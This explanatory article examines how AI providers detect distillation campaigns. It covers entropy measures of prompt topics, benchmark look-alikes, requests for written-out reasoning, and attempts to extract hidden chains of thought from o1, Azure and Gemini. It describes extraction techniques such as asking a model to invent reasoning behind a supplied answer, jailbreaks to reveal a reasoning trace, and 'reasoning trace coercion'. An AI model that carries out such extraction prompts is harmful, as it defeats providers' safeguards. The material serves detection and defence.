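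| Moonshot | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, computer vision | Software engineering, maths |
| MiniMax | Agentic coding, tool use | Chain of thought, software engineering |
| Alibaba | Agentic tasks, software engineering, low-level code for chips, long tasks | Software engineering, customer service dialogue, image and character creation |
| StepFun | Not named | Coding, agent functions |

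CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that the advisory accuses Moonshot of sending millions of queries in areas that also include data analysis and computer vision. This makes the two accounts more similar.

Coding and agent work appear in nearly every row. DeepSeek's list in the advisory is much broader, ranging from legal work to creative writing. The agencies' lists also mix subjects with training methods such as "supervised fine-tuning optimization", so they aren't a breakdown of prompts by subject. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies say how many prompts went to each skill, so outsiders can't calculate how prompts were spread across skills in any of these campaigns.

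According to SecureWorld, the advisory cites volumes of thousands to millions of queries on a single topic, "far exceeding legitimate use". Millions would be striking from a small group of accounts, but thousands isn't a workable threshold, because an airline's assistant could easily receive that many questions about baggage in a day.

A distillation campaign can switch from one provider's model to another's. In its September threat report, Anthropic describes how Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity skills from Claude Fable and gave up when the model's safeguards interfered. Zhipu then sent its security challenges to another US company's model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers, so the requests Anthropic received from the campaign were mostly for grading.

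The subjects of the prompts do not limit what the student model learns. Anthropic reports from its own experiments that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or cyber tasks even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. General reasoning seems to carry over to these tasks. A provider that watches only for prompts on dangerous subjects could miss the exchanges that give a student model those abilities.

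### The MiniMax switch

Anthropic released a new Claude model while MiniMax's campaign was still running, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. SecureWorld reports that the agencies took this as a sign that MiniMax was monitoring providers and had its infrastructure ready.

A quick move to a new model doesn't show much by itself, because developers like to try new models and some software switches to the latest version automatically. The move is useful evidence because the provider can compare the tasks before and after it. If requests from many accounts move together, with the same narrow mix of coding tasks, one organisation probably controls the accounts, since unrelated customers would bring different workloads.

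The other half of the traffic is harder to explain. MiniMax may have wanted to finish a dataset with one consistent teacher, or it may have used the older model for easier tasks. Anthropic hasn't published the mix of tasks before or after the switch.

### Measuring the spread

To measure coverage, a provider first has to label each prompt by subject and difficulty. A language model can do this by choosing a subject from a fixed list and a difficulty level, perhaps on a scale from primary school to expert. The difficulty labels are less reliable because a question that looks simple can be hard. For questions with checkable answers, the provider could instead run each question through a weak model several times and use the failure rate as the measure of difficulty.

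The usual measure of how widely something spreads is Shannon entropy. If a share p_i of the prompts falls in subject i, the entropy in bits is

H = − Σ p_i log₂ p_i

Entropy is zero when every prompt is on one subject. With K subjects, it reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when they all receive the same share. Suppose a provider sorts prompts into 20 subjects. An account with 5 percent of its prompts in each has an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. An account with a 60/20/10/10 split over four subjects has 1.57 bits, and one with 95 percent in one subject and 5 percent in another has 0.29 bits.

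Dividing the entropy by its maximum gives evenness, which runs from zero to one. The three accounts score 1, 0.36 and 0.07. To account for difficulty, the provider can calculate evenness over a grid of subjects and difficulty levels. Twenty subjects at five levels make 100 cells, with a maximum entropy of log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. A collector who covers all 20 subjects equally but only at university level has an entropy of 4.32 bits, so evenness over the grid falls to 0.65.

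A script that works to a quota can also produce suspiciously even counts. If 10,000 prompts landed at random in 100 equally likely cells, each cell would get about 100, give or take 10. Counts from a script that requests exactly 100 per cell show almost no variation, while counts from human traffic vary much more than chance would produce. Labelling errors make the difference harder to detect, and GLAN samples its concepts at random, so a provider is unlikely to see perfect quotas.

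Entropy takes no account of which subjects are popular. For that, the provider can use divergence, which compares an account's shares, p_i, with the shares in normal traffic, q_i:

D = Σ p_i log₂ (p_i / q_i)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match. Suppose programming makes up 40 percent of normal traffic, medicine 5 percent and law 2 percent, with the other 17 subjects sharing the rest equally. The mixed user below asks mainly about programming and otherwise about three of those 17 subjects. Each concentrated account has its remaining 5 percent in medicine.

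| Account | Entropy (bits) | Divergence from normal traffic (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Even sweep of all 20 subjects | 4.32 | 0.50 |
| Mixed user, 60/20/10/10 | 1.57 | 1.22 |
| 95 percent programming | 0.29 | 1.19 |
| 95 percent law | 0.29 | 5.29 |

The law account stands out immediately, but the sweep has the lowest divergence of the four. Total traffic is broad because it combines many people with different interests, so an account with prompts on every subject resembles the total more than any single person's traffic does. The sweep is unusual because of its high entropy, so a provider that measured only divergence would miss it.

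The programming account is also hard to classify because it could belong to a campaign or a software company, and its divergence is about the same as the mixed user's. Entropy doesn't help either, because a firm that does one kind of work has the same low value as a campaign that collects one skill. For example, a legal publisher and a collector of legal reasoning would get identical scores on both measures.

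A provider might be able to tell the publisher from the collector by using finer labels and calculating evenness again within law alone. The publisher probably handles a few kinds of document of similar difficulty, while the collector may want everything from parking fines to international arbitration. The new calculation would at least distinguish a varied collection from a repetitive business, although a large law firm could look varied too.

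The choice of labels also affects every number here. Most developers look extremely concentrated if all programming counts as one subject, but fairly broad if the provider splits it by language and type of task. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same list of subjects.

### How much traffic to measure at once

The amount of traffic matters as much as the labels. An account with 26 prompts can fill at most 26 cells of a 100-cell grid. A single day of traffic can also mislead. GLAN's procedure goes through one discipline at a time, so traffic from a similar script might look like a chemistry business one day and a history business the next, and the sweep across subjects would become visible only over weeks.

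Pooling more traffic brings back the problem of dilution. Liu and colleagues treat a window of traffic as a mixture, which can come from one account, a group of accounts or everyone over a short interval. If a share ρ of the window belongs to an attacker, its distribution is

(1 − ρ) × normal traffic + ρ × attack traffic

Using the figures above, suppose a campaign that asks only about law makes up 5 percent of all prompts. Law's share rises from 2 percent to 6.9 percent, which a provider would notice. If an even sweep makes up the same 5 percent, law's share rises only to 2.15 percent, an increase that a busy week could easily cause. A sweep is easier to find in a group of linked accounts than in traffic as a whole.

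The idea of pooling accounts to see how much they have covered together predates modern language models. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) describes a monitor for decision trees, simple models that reach an answer through a series of tests on the input. For example, a bank's tree might check an applicant's income and age, then approve or refuse a loan. Each path through the tree corresponds to a region of possible inputs, such as everyone under 30 who earns more than a certain amount.

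For each region, the monitor records the lowest and highest value that a user has tried for each input. These limits form a box. If the region is 10 units wide and 10 high, and the user's queries run from 2 to 7 in one direction and from 1 to 9 in the other, the box covers 5 × 8 = 40 of the region's 100 units. The monitor calculates the share covered for each possible answer, such as "approve", and weights it by how common that answer is in the training data. It adds these weighted shares to get the extraction status, and warns the model's owner when the status passes a threshold.

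Kesarwani and colleagues then simulated ten users attacking a model at the same time. After each had sent 1,000 queries, the best-informed single user had an extraction status of 28 percent. Three users together reached 51 percent, and five reached 69 percent. A limit of 50 percent per account would not have caught any of them.

The box is a crude measure because two queries in opposite corners of a region are enough to make it cover the whole region. A language model also has no regions of known size, so nobody can say what fraction of all possible questions a user has asked. The nearest equivalent is the share of cells in a grid that a group of accounts has filled. Any large group of unrelated users will also fill most of a grid, so a suspected group has to be compared with innocent groups that send about as many prompts.

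### What ordinary use looks like

Providers can measure normal traffic without having staff read it. *Clio* (2024), by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a system in which a model summarises each conversation and a program clusters the summaries by their embeddings. A model then names the clusters and arranges them in a hierarchy. Analysts see only the clusters, and the system discards those too small to protect users' privacy.

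Clio identifies subjects from the traffic itself, so it can find ones that nobody thought to list. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that produced spam for search engines. No single conversation in the network broke the rules, but the accounts used similar prompt structures.

Published studies show that the normal mix of tasks depends heavily on the product. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, classified messages from OpenAI's consumer plans. Nearly 80 percent of use fell under practical guidance, writing or seeking information. About 10 percent of messages were requests for tutoring or teaching, and only 4.2 percent were about programming.

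Claude's users do a lot of programming. The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports that matches conversations to a US government list of work tasks. Its January 2026 edition found that in November 2025, computer and mathematical tasks made up about a third of conversations in the Claude app and nearly half of API traffic. Business use through the API was also more concentrated, with the ten most common tasks accounting for 32 percent of it, compared with 24 percent of use in the app.

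These differences change the result of a test considerably. Ignoring the other 5 percent, an account with 95 percent of its prompts on programming would diverge from the ChatGPT figure by about 4.3 bits, but from a baseline in which half of all traffic is programming by only about 0.9 bits. The categories in the two studies don't match exactly, but a provider can't use another company's traffic as its baseline, or its own chat app's traffic as the baseline for its API.

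Nearly every accused company wanted coding skills, but coding is also the most common legitimate use of Claude, which makes concentrated campaigns harder to detect. A campaign for legal reasoning would stand out by subject alone, while detecting one for coding would require other evidence, such as the contents of its requests to act as a coding agent.

Published baselines are also limited because they combine all users' activity. A service where half the users only write code and half only write essays has the same average as one where every user does both equally. To judge whether an account is unusually broad or narrow, a provider needs to know how entropy varies between accounts, and neither study reports this.

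If a company relays its own customers' requests, as Anthropic says DeepSeek and Moonshot did, that traffic would also look normal on these measures, because the subjects depend on what those customers need.

### Benchmark runs and simulated users

Benchmark runs are the innocent traffic that most resembles a sweep. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, some of which come in separate school, college or professional versions. A complete run has an entropy across subjects of 5.42 bits out of a possible 5.83, or an evenness of 0.93. It falls short of 1 mainly because the subjects differ in size, with 1,534 questions on professional law and only 100 on abstract algebra.

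Other benchmarks look like concentrated campaigns. As the last section described, runs of GSM8K set off one of Khilar's detectors in 79 to 80 percent of weeks. When Khilar had innocent accounts run MMLU instead, the same detector went off in only 2 to 7 percent of weeks. The lower rate means fewer false alarms for evaluators, but it suggests that the detector would also miss a broad distillation sweep.

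Khilar concluded that the detector responds to coordinated groups that ask about a topic ordinary traffic rarely covers, whatever their reason. Khilar had designed it on the theory that distillation prompts stay on one topic without repetition, whereas innocent groups repeat themselves a lot. The experiments didn't support this theory. Detection fell only from 88 to 80 percent when the simulated campaign included four rephrasings of each problem, and from 79 to 73 percent when it included exact repeats.

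Simpler measures did worse. Khilar scored groups by how concentrated their topics were, and separately by how much their prompts resembled a dataset rather than a chat. These scores ranked a campaign above an innocent group 69 to 84 percent of the time. But with the threshold set to allow 1 percent false alarms, they detected no campaigns, because the most dataset-like accounts in every week were innocent. This is the best available test of topic concentration as a warning sign.

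Evaluators are also a regular part of the traffic. The September 2025 edition of the Economic Index found that about 5 percent of Claude's API traffic involved developing and evaluating AI systems. Academic researchers also sweep across languages, countries or school subjects to test whether a model's accuracy differs between them. To make sure the model hasn't seen the questions in training, some write new ones from a taxonomy, which is very close to what GLAN does.

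The questions an account sends can help show whether it is evaluating a model or collecting training data. Li and colleagues removed any of their 10 million pairs that contained a question from the benchmarks they planned to use, because training on those would have made the results meaningless. Other careful developers do the same. If a large share of an account's prompts are published test questions, the account is therefore more likely to be evaluating a model than collecting training data. But people running a distillation campaign also have to check how their student compares with the teacher, so the same organisation may send both kinds of prompts.

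Size and duration also help distinguish evaluation from distillation. An MMLU run ends after 14,042 questions, while GLAN needed 10 million answers. Evaluators often start on the day a new model comes out, so their traffic can resemble MiniMax's switch to a new model for a day or two. After that, an evaluator has usually asked all its questions, whereas MiniMax still had data to collect. Private test sets are harder to recognise because the provider has no published copy to compare them with.

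Companies that simulate users produce a pattern similar to Persona Hub's. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes a collection of 8.3 billion personas and 1,010 tasks in more than 25 domains, including finance and healthcare, for testing surveys, chatbots, websites and apps. A shop could use such a system to test its checkout page on thousands of simulated customers. The prompts would vary by persona and cover many situations, but the model would play the customer, whereas Persona Hub uses personas only to vary the maths problems.

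Mistaking an evaluator for a distiller could do lasting damage. SecureWorld reports that the agencies want providers to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, but to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of any change. A provider can only do that if it can distinguish the two groups. If it secretly weakens its answers to a benchmark run, the published score will be based on worse answers than ordinary customers get.

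## Requests for written-out reasoning

An evaluator can score a question from the answer alone, but a collector usually wants the reasoning steps as well. Providers charge by the token, and the steps can take up far more tokens than the answer. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1 model wrote an average of 6,131 tokens of reasoning per question. A customer who requests that much text thousands of times presumably has a use for the reasoning itself.

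### What the steps teach

In a harder version of the journey question, a van covers 75 kilometres at 60 kilometres an hour, stops for 20 minutes, then covers another 75 kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour. The answer is three hours and five minutes. A student model trained only on the question and answer has to get from one to the other in a single step, and it could fit the example by memorising it. Written-out reasoning breaks the problem into 75 minutes of driving, a 20-minute stop and another 90 minutes of driving, which add up to 185 minutes. Each step takes one simple operation that also appears in other problems.

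Training on written-out steps also corrects the student at many more tokens than training on a bare answer, because the quantity L from the first section sums the student's errors over every token.

Training on a teacher's written-out reasoning also prepares a student well for reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct attempt only if the student makes one. If a student solves a problem 1 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8 percent. If imitating the teacher raises the success rate to 10 percent, that chance rises to about 57 percent.

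Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, saw this pattern on maths tests. Reinforcement learning nearly always improved accuracy on a single attempt more than distillation did, while distillation was better at raising the chance of getting at least one correct answer in many attempts. Models trained with distillation and then reinforcement learning scored highest, although the researchers only had the resources to test that combination on models with up to 3 billion parameters.

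### Full reasoning against summaries and answers

Because R1 shows its reasoning, Zhang and colleagues could measure what a student model loses when it is trained without that reasoning. They trained copies of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on R1's responses to 10,000 questions. Some copies learned from the answers alone, some from the answers with short summaries of the reasoning, and some from the answers with the full reasoning.

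Anthropic and OpenAI have run similar comparisons with their own models as teachers. Anthropic published *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* in October 2026. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, reported its results for students trained on Claude Opus 4.8 and tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed in November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), OpenAI had an "Astra-class" model do programming and defensive security work. It trained one copy of a student on summaries of the model's reasoning and another on the full text, added a little reinforcement learning, and gave both copies two cybersecurity tests.

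The table gives the students' scores in percent.

| Experiment | Test | Answers alone | Summaries | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen student | MATH500 (competition maths) | 61.0 | 63.0 | 79.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama student | MATH500 | 44.0 | 45.8 | 64.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Qwen student | JEEBench (maths and science) | 21.6 | 24.0 | 44.8 |
| Anthropic | SWE-bench Verified | – | 71.8 | 80.4 |
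| OpenAI | ExploitBench | – | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| OpenAI | SEC-bench Pro | – | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Training on full reasoning gives the highest score in every row. Qwen scored 71.2 percent on MATH500 before any of this training, and training on R1's answers alone lowered its score by ten points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's makers had already tuned it carefully for such tests, and that the short answers disrupted the way it reasoned.

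The 8.6-point difference between Anthropic's two scores measures the benefit of full reasoning over summaries, but without a starting score, readers can't tell how much the student gained from Claude altogether.

OpenAI's result depends on how many tokens the student can use. The scores in the table come from the largest allowance, about 520,000 tokens. With about 16,000, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench, by 18.0 percent to 13.6, probably because a student that has learned to reason at length runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer. Both companies also have a commercial interest in showing that the reasoning they withhold is valuable, though the university experiment also suggests that it is.

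Training a student model on incomplete reasoning can be worse than training it on none. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment in which students learned to carry out tasks on websites from a teacher whose blocks of reasoning averaged 1,011 characters. The students' success rate was 41.5 percent with the full blocks and 33.6 percent with no reasoning. It was 31.0 percent when each block was cut at 500 characters and 26.8 percent when cut at 250, perhaps because the students learned to stop in the middle of a thought. This may be why the data analyst prompt that Anthropic published specifies "complete" reasoning.

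Javaheri and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that exact reasoning isn't indispensable. They used a weak model to expand summaries into longer, approximate reasoning, then trained a student on the result. After reinforcement learning, the student improved about as much as one trained on full reasoning. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's experiment, which used unexpanded summaries and different tasks. But if approximate reasoning is good enough, a collector can send plain questions and save the answers and summaries without ever requesting reasoning, and a detector that looks for such requests would miss it.

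### From Orca to OpenThoughts

Collecting explanations from a stronger model became popular with Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Subhabrata Mukherjee and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in June 2023. They trained it on about 5 million responses from ChatGPT and 1 million from GPT-4. The questions came from FLAN, a public collection of language tasks. Before each question, the researchers put one of 16 system prompts, most of which called for an explanation. One told the stronger model to "think step-by-step and justify your steps".

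On Big-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored 49.7 percent, slightly ahead of ChatGPT. Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, scored 23.3 percent. Vicuna was trained on only about 70,000 conversations, so explanations don't account for all of the difference.

The provider would have seen Orca's requests as 16 instructions spread over millions of unrelated tasks. A collector who uses an open reasoning model today doesn't need the instructions. OpenThoughts-114k, a public dataset from early 2025, contains about 114,000 problems in maths, science, programming and logic, each with R1's reasoning and final answer. R1 outputs its reasoning openly, so the dataset's makers only had to save it. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes this combination of prompt, reasoning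 and answer as the standard material for distilling a reasoning model. It also notes the drawback that student models learn from the teacher to reason for longer than necessary.

With a closed model, the same request returns an answer and at most a summary of the reasoning. The simplest way for a collector to get the full reasoning is to ask the model to write out its steps in the visible answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body for AI companies, lists collecting chains of thought among the most urgent forms of unauthorised distillation.

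### One instruction for every task

The signal is prompts that ask for complete reasoning, in a format a program can extract, across tasks that have little else in common. Alibaba's tags around Claude's reasoning are the clearest published example. A request in WildChat for System 1 and System 2 thinking follows the same pattern.

A collector who can adjust how much the model thinks may still need to ask for written-out reasoning. In the web-agent study, giving the teacher, Gemini 3 Pro, a larger thinking budget didn't make its written reasoning longer. The researchers suspect that the model did more of its thinking internally and wrote out a more condensed version.

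A provider can look for this signal by separating each prompt's fixed instruction from the material that changes, then using a classifier to mark the instructions that ask for reasoning. It can then apply the evenness measure from the last section to those prompts alone. For example, a tutoring company that asks for worked steps and sends 80 percent maths problems and 20 percent physics has an evenness of 0.17 over a list of 20 subjects. A collector that uses one instruction for prompts spread equally across all 20 subjects scores 1.

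A company that runs a general chatbot would also score high if it added "explain your reasoning" to whatever its users type. The provider would still have to check whether the questions read like real users' messages.

Another measurement is the length of the reasoning in a response relative to the answer. A customer who gets ten pages of reasoning before a one-line answer, hundreds of times a day, is paying almost entirely for the reasoning. A person checking a doubtful result might want that much reasoning once. Anthropic said in February that its detection systems cover attempts to draw out chains of thought for training data, but it gave no error rate for those systems.

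### Reasoning written after the answer

According to Anthropic, some prompts in DeepSeek's campaign gave Claude a completed response and asked it to imagine the internal reasoning behind that response and write it out step by step.

In the van example, such a prompt would contain the question and the answer of three hours and five minutes, and Claude would supply the steps of 75, 20 and 90 minutes. The collector then has a question, reasoning and an answer, the same three parts as a record in OpenThoughts. Claude writes the steps as an ordinary reply, so its protected reasoning stays hidden. A filter that checks the output for leaked protected reasoning would therefore find nothing, and the provider has to recognise the request from the prompt.

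Starting from a finished answer also lets the collector choose answers known to be right. When a model reasons forwards, it sometimes reaches a wrong answer, and someone has to find and discard those examples. Open research also starts from finished answers for this reason. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes a way to build reasoning for a student model from a question, some evidence and a verified answer, without any reference reasoning to copy.

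Anthropic paraphrased DeepSeek's prompts instead of publishing them, and didn't say who wrote the completed responses or how many of the campaign's exchanges took this form. The prompts could look identical whether the responses came from Claude or from a dataset with an answer key. If Claude had written them earlier, DeepSeek was probably trying to replace reasoning that Claude had withheld. If they came from a dataset, DeepSeek was adding steps to material it already had.

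The reasoning Claude writes in reply may not resemble what any model did to produce the response. Even a model's account of its own work can be wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one.

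Zhang and colleagues gave a small Qwen model R1's answers with summaries of the reasoning, prompted it to write out the full reasoning, and compared the results with R1's originals. The Qwen model's versions averaged 979 tokens, against 6,131 for R1's, and the two scored 35 on a measure of shared tokens that runs from 0 to 100. Claude is far more capable than that Qwen model, so the figures don't carry over to DeepSeek's prompts, but they do show that a plausible derivation can be very different from the original.

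A student model can still learn from reasoning its teacher never carried out, provided the steps are sound. Zhang and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct reasoning and used its output to train the Qwen student. The student scored 36.3 percent on JEEBench, about midway between the results for summaries and for R1's own reasoning. On MATH500 it scored 71.8 percent, almost the same as before this training, whereas training on summaries had lowered the score to 63.0 percent.

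Part of what goes missing may be the mistakes and corrections, because a model that already knows the answer has no reason to try a wrong approach and turn back. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a rewriting method that removes a model's self-talk and reorders its intermediate conclusions. People could still get the information they needed from the rewritten text, but student models learned less from it. A collector therefore has reason to request the thinking, with its doubts and checks, while most people would prefer a clean explanation. The word "imagine" in Anthropic's description of the DeepSeek prompts fits this, although it's hard to be sure without the prompts.

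### Who else wants the steps

Asking a model to think step by step was common advice years before these campaigns. In 2022, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to GSM8K maths problems, and a GPT-3 model's accuracy rose from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. The phrase spread into many guides and prompts. OpenAI later advised developers that it was unnecessary with reasoning models, which work through a problem without being told to, but few people edit a prompt that already works.

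Many customers also need to read the reasoning, from auditors to teachers who want a worked solution to put on the board. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) argues that developers who run agents need it too. The chain of thought isn't always reliable, according to O'Shei, but it is often the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions, and seeing it early can prevent a destructive action. Such a developer would collect reasoning over many different tasks, in a format that monitoring software can read, so their requests would match most of the distillation signal.

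Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof. A researcher and a distiller can request the same proof in the same words, and a provider that removed steps to hinder the distiller would ruin the proof for the researcher. A request for reasoning is weak evidence of distillation by itself, so a provider also has to consider other features of the prompt.

An answer already in the prompt is the most useful of these signs. It largely rules out benchmark runs, since an evaluator wouldn't show the model the answer to a test question. A teacher with an answer key may also include the answer and ask for the working, but is likely to say who the explanation is for and to want it short enough for a 14-year-old to follow. Grading requests also include an answer, but they ask for a score or a verdict.

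A request for output that a program can read is weaker evidence of distillation, because nearly all business software needs such output. Hicke and Tomlinson's labelling of Copilot conversations needed it too. It would be unusual for a format to require the full reasoning, separate from the answer, and allow only one line for the answer itself.

The amount of detail requested is therefore worth recording. *Conscious Data Contribution via Community-Driven Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (2025) uses a scale that runs from the essential reasoning and a conclusion up to detailed deductions with intermediate calculations and several rounds of checking. Most readers want something near the bottom of that scale, but a request for little detail doesn't rule out distillation. The same study includes a prompt that condenses reasoning to 280 characters and forbids headings and commentary.

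Occasionally a prompt shows that the customer has no use for the answer. *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026) includes a prompt that has a model think through how it would summarise a text, with the instruction "Output only your reasoning process, and do not provide the final summary." An ordinary customer, such as a law firm, would want the summary. Such prompts are probably rare even among distillers, because a student model needs to learn when to stop reasoning. When the researchers trained naively on reasoning alone, their student often responded to a request for a summary with more reasoning.

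More often, the provider has to infer that the customer has no use for the answer, for instance because the questions are published exercises with published solutions. The legal prompt is very explicit, and a provider that found it would be right to suspect distillation. However, it came from academics building a small model to summarise court opinions, not from a rival's campaign.

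## Attempts to reveal hidden reasoning, from the o1 warnings to the classifiers of 2026

Requests for reasoning that a provider has chosen to withhold are less normal than requests for a model to show its working. OpenAI began policing requests for hidden reasoning within days of releasing its first reasoning models.

### The warnings of September 2024

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. Both models wrote a long chain of thought before answering, but ChatGPT showed users only a summary written by a second model. Developers who used the API paid for the hidden tokens as output. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, wrote that OpenAI suggested allowing about 25,000 of these tokens for prompts that suited the new models.

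Many users tried to uncover what the summaries left out. OpenAI soon emailed some of them, accusing them of "attempting to circumvent safeguards", telling them to stop, and warning that they could lose access to "GPT-4o with Reasoning", apparently its internal name for o1.

Several recipients blamed the warning on particular words in their prompts. Lodhi, in *OpenAI Threatens People Who Try to Probe New ChatGPT Models*, reported that a Twitter user called thebes blamed the words "reasoning trace". Lukas Bogacz and Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, reported the same trigger. Dyusha Gritsevskiy blamed "internal reasoning". Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, reported that some users thought the word "reasoning" alone was enough to trigger the warning.

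In the strangest case, a policy warning appeared in the chat after Goodside told the model *not* to reveal anything about its reasoning trace, according to *please halt this activity*, a news article from the time.

Marco Figueroa of Mozilla got an email after a series of jailbreaks, prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. Figueroa complained of being on the "get banned list" for safety testing and told OpenAI that "we are researching for good!"

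OpenAI had said at the launch that it hid the reasoning partly because it wanted to read the model's unfiltered chain of thought, for example to check for signs that the model was manipulating a user. Training the chain of thought to follow content policies would have defeated that purpose, so OpenAI didn't do it, and it didn't want customers to see the unfiltered text. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage". Willison took the latter to mean that OpenAI didn't want rivals to train on reasoning it had invested in. OpenAI said it had taught the model to repeat useful ideas from its reasoning in the answer, to partly make up for hiding the rest.

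Willison called the decision to hide the details "a big step backwards", because developers need to know how a model handled a complicated prompt. Landymore added that secrecy leaves OpenAI with more of the responsibility for making the model safe, and makes work harder for red-teamers, who attack models to find their flaws.

### What one phrase can show

None of these users could see OpenAI's detector. A user who tries jailbreaks for an evening sends many prompts before an email arrives, so the phrase they remember may not be the one that triggered the warning. Goodside's warning is better evidence because it appeared in the chat, but it is only one case.

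A detector that only searched for the phrase "reasoning trace" would miss distillers who used other words, and it would flag many people who didn't want to see a trace. A student might paste in a news article about o1 and ask for a summary. An airline might tell its support assistant to keep its reasoning trace out of replies to passengers, which is roughly what Goodside did.

Figueroa's prompts were attempts to get past the safeguards, so the warning wasn't a mistake of this kind. Even a much better detector would have flagged them. The text of a jailbreak can be identical whether the sender plans to report the flaw, show it to friends or train a model on the results.

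The sender's next requests are more informative. A curious user may be satisfied with one or two chains of thought, and a tester can stop after showing that a method works. A collector has to repeat the request for every question in the planned dataset. The questions probably differ as well. In o1's first days, people enjoyed asking it "How many words are in your response to this prompt?", which Willison included in a short list of favourites. A collector would be more likely to send thousands of maths exercises with known answers.

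The 2024 warnings therefore made more sense as a way to hide the reasoning from everyone than as a way to find distillers. Some users thought the detector was poor even for that purpose. One person in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Flagged for potentially violating our usage policy*, complained of "lots of false positives" and a month-long problem that staff hadn't acknowledged. OpenAI published no error rate, so it's hard to know how typical this was.

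### The rules since o1

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. In mid-2025, its documentation listed even summaries of the reasoning as "limited access only" for o3 and o4-mini, two later models in the same series. Customers with access could request a summary through a setting. Microsoft warned that trying to extract the raw reasoning in any other way might violate its acceptable use policy, and that it could slow or suspend the accounts of customers it caught. One sentence in a thread on its support site, *Tracking ID Q_3X-BQ0 and Incident ID 690203503*, mentions safeguards against both raw chains of thought and biosecurity content.

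Ordinary developers also wanted to see the hidden reasoning. In *Clarification on Chat Completion Roles, Capabilities, and Exposing Chain-of-Thought for o4-mini*, posted on Microsoft's site in May 2025, Harinath J (2025) asked how to expose the model's internal reasoning, alongside routine questions about message types and token limits. Someone running a secret distillation campaign would be unlikely to ask Microsoft for help.

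In a GitHub discussion, *Enabling Reasoning Steps Feature in Compliance with AUP*, another customer describes a more serious notice from Microsoft about "Chain-of-Thought (CoT) distillation violations". The customer's organisation had built an internal assistant that showed its reasoning steps, because people doing regulated work needed to know why the model had reached a conclusion. The customer gives "think step by step" and "explain your reasoning" as examples of the prompt patterns at issue.

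This is only the customer's account, and the organisation's other prompts may have looked more suspicious. But if those phrases alone triggered Microsoft's detector, it was flagging wording that prompt-writing guides had recommended for years. It had also applied the label "distillation" to a feature that many compliance departments would demand.

OpenAI has since made its rules more explicit. According to 日本時事新聞, a revised usage policy that took effect on 20 November 2026 bans attempts to extract protected reasoning. It also bans using OpenAI's models or their outputs to write training data, create tasks, grade answers or filter data for a competing model. The restrictions apply even to people who do this for someone else and never train a model themselves.

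This policy prohibits any attempt to extract protected reasoning, even out of curiosity. This makes enforcement simpler, but a provider that counts every violation as distillation will greatly overestimate how much distillation it has found.

### Google's 100,000 prompts

In February 2026, Google reported the same signal on a much larger scale. Its Gemini models usually show users only a summary of their reasoning. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attempts, which Google calls "reasoning trace coercion", to make Gemini write out its full reasoning. Google identified more than 100,000 prompts in one campaign.

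Google quotes only one line from these prompts, which required the "thinking content" to be in the same language as the user's message. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the sender wanted to copy Gemini's reasoning across many kinds of task in languages other than English.

A developer has a good reason to care which language a model reasons in. Reasoning models often reason in English, or switch between languages, when the question is in another language. DeepSeek found that R1 mixed languages in its chain of thought during training, and added a reward for sticking to one. A company that wants its student model to reason in Thai needs examples of reasoning in Thai, and these are scarce on the web.

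A business could write the same instruction for innocent reasons. A Brazilian bank, for example, might want to show customers a short account in Portuguese of how its assistant reached an answer, and it could easily send 100,000 prompts in a few weeks. But its customers would mostly ask about cards, loans and transfers, while Google saw questions on a wide variety of tasks.

The case combines three signals: a shared instruction, broad task coverage, and an interest in reasoning that the provider withholds. Each could be harmless alone, but together they make Google's reading plausible. However, Google didn't publish the questions, the rest of the instruction, the number of accounts or the time period. The quoted line only sets the language of the reasoning, so any instruction meant to make Gemini reveal that reasoning must have been elsewhere in the prompt.

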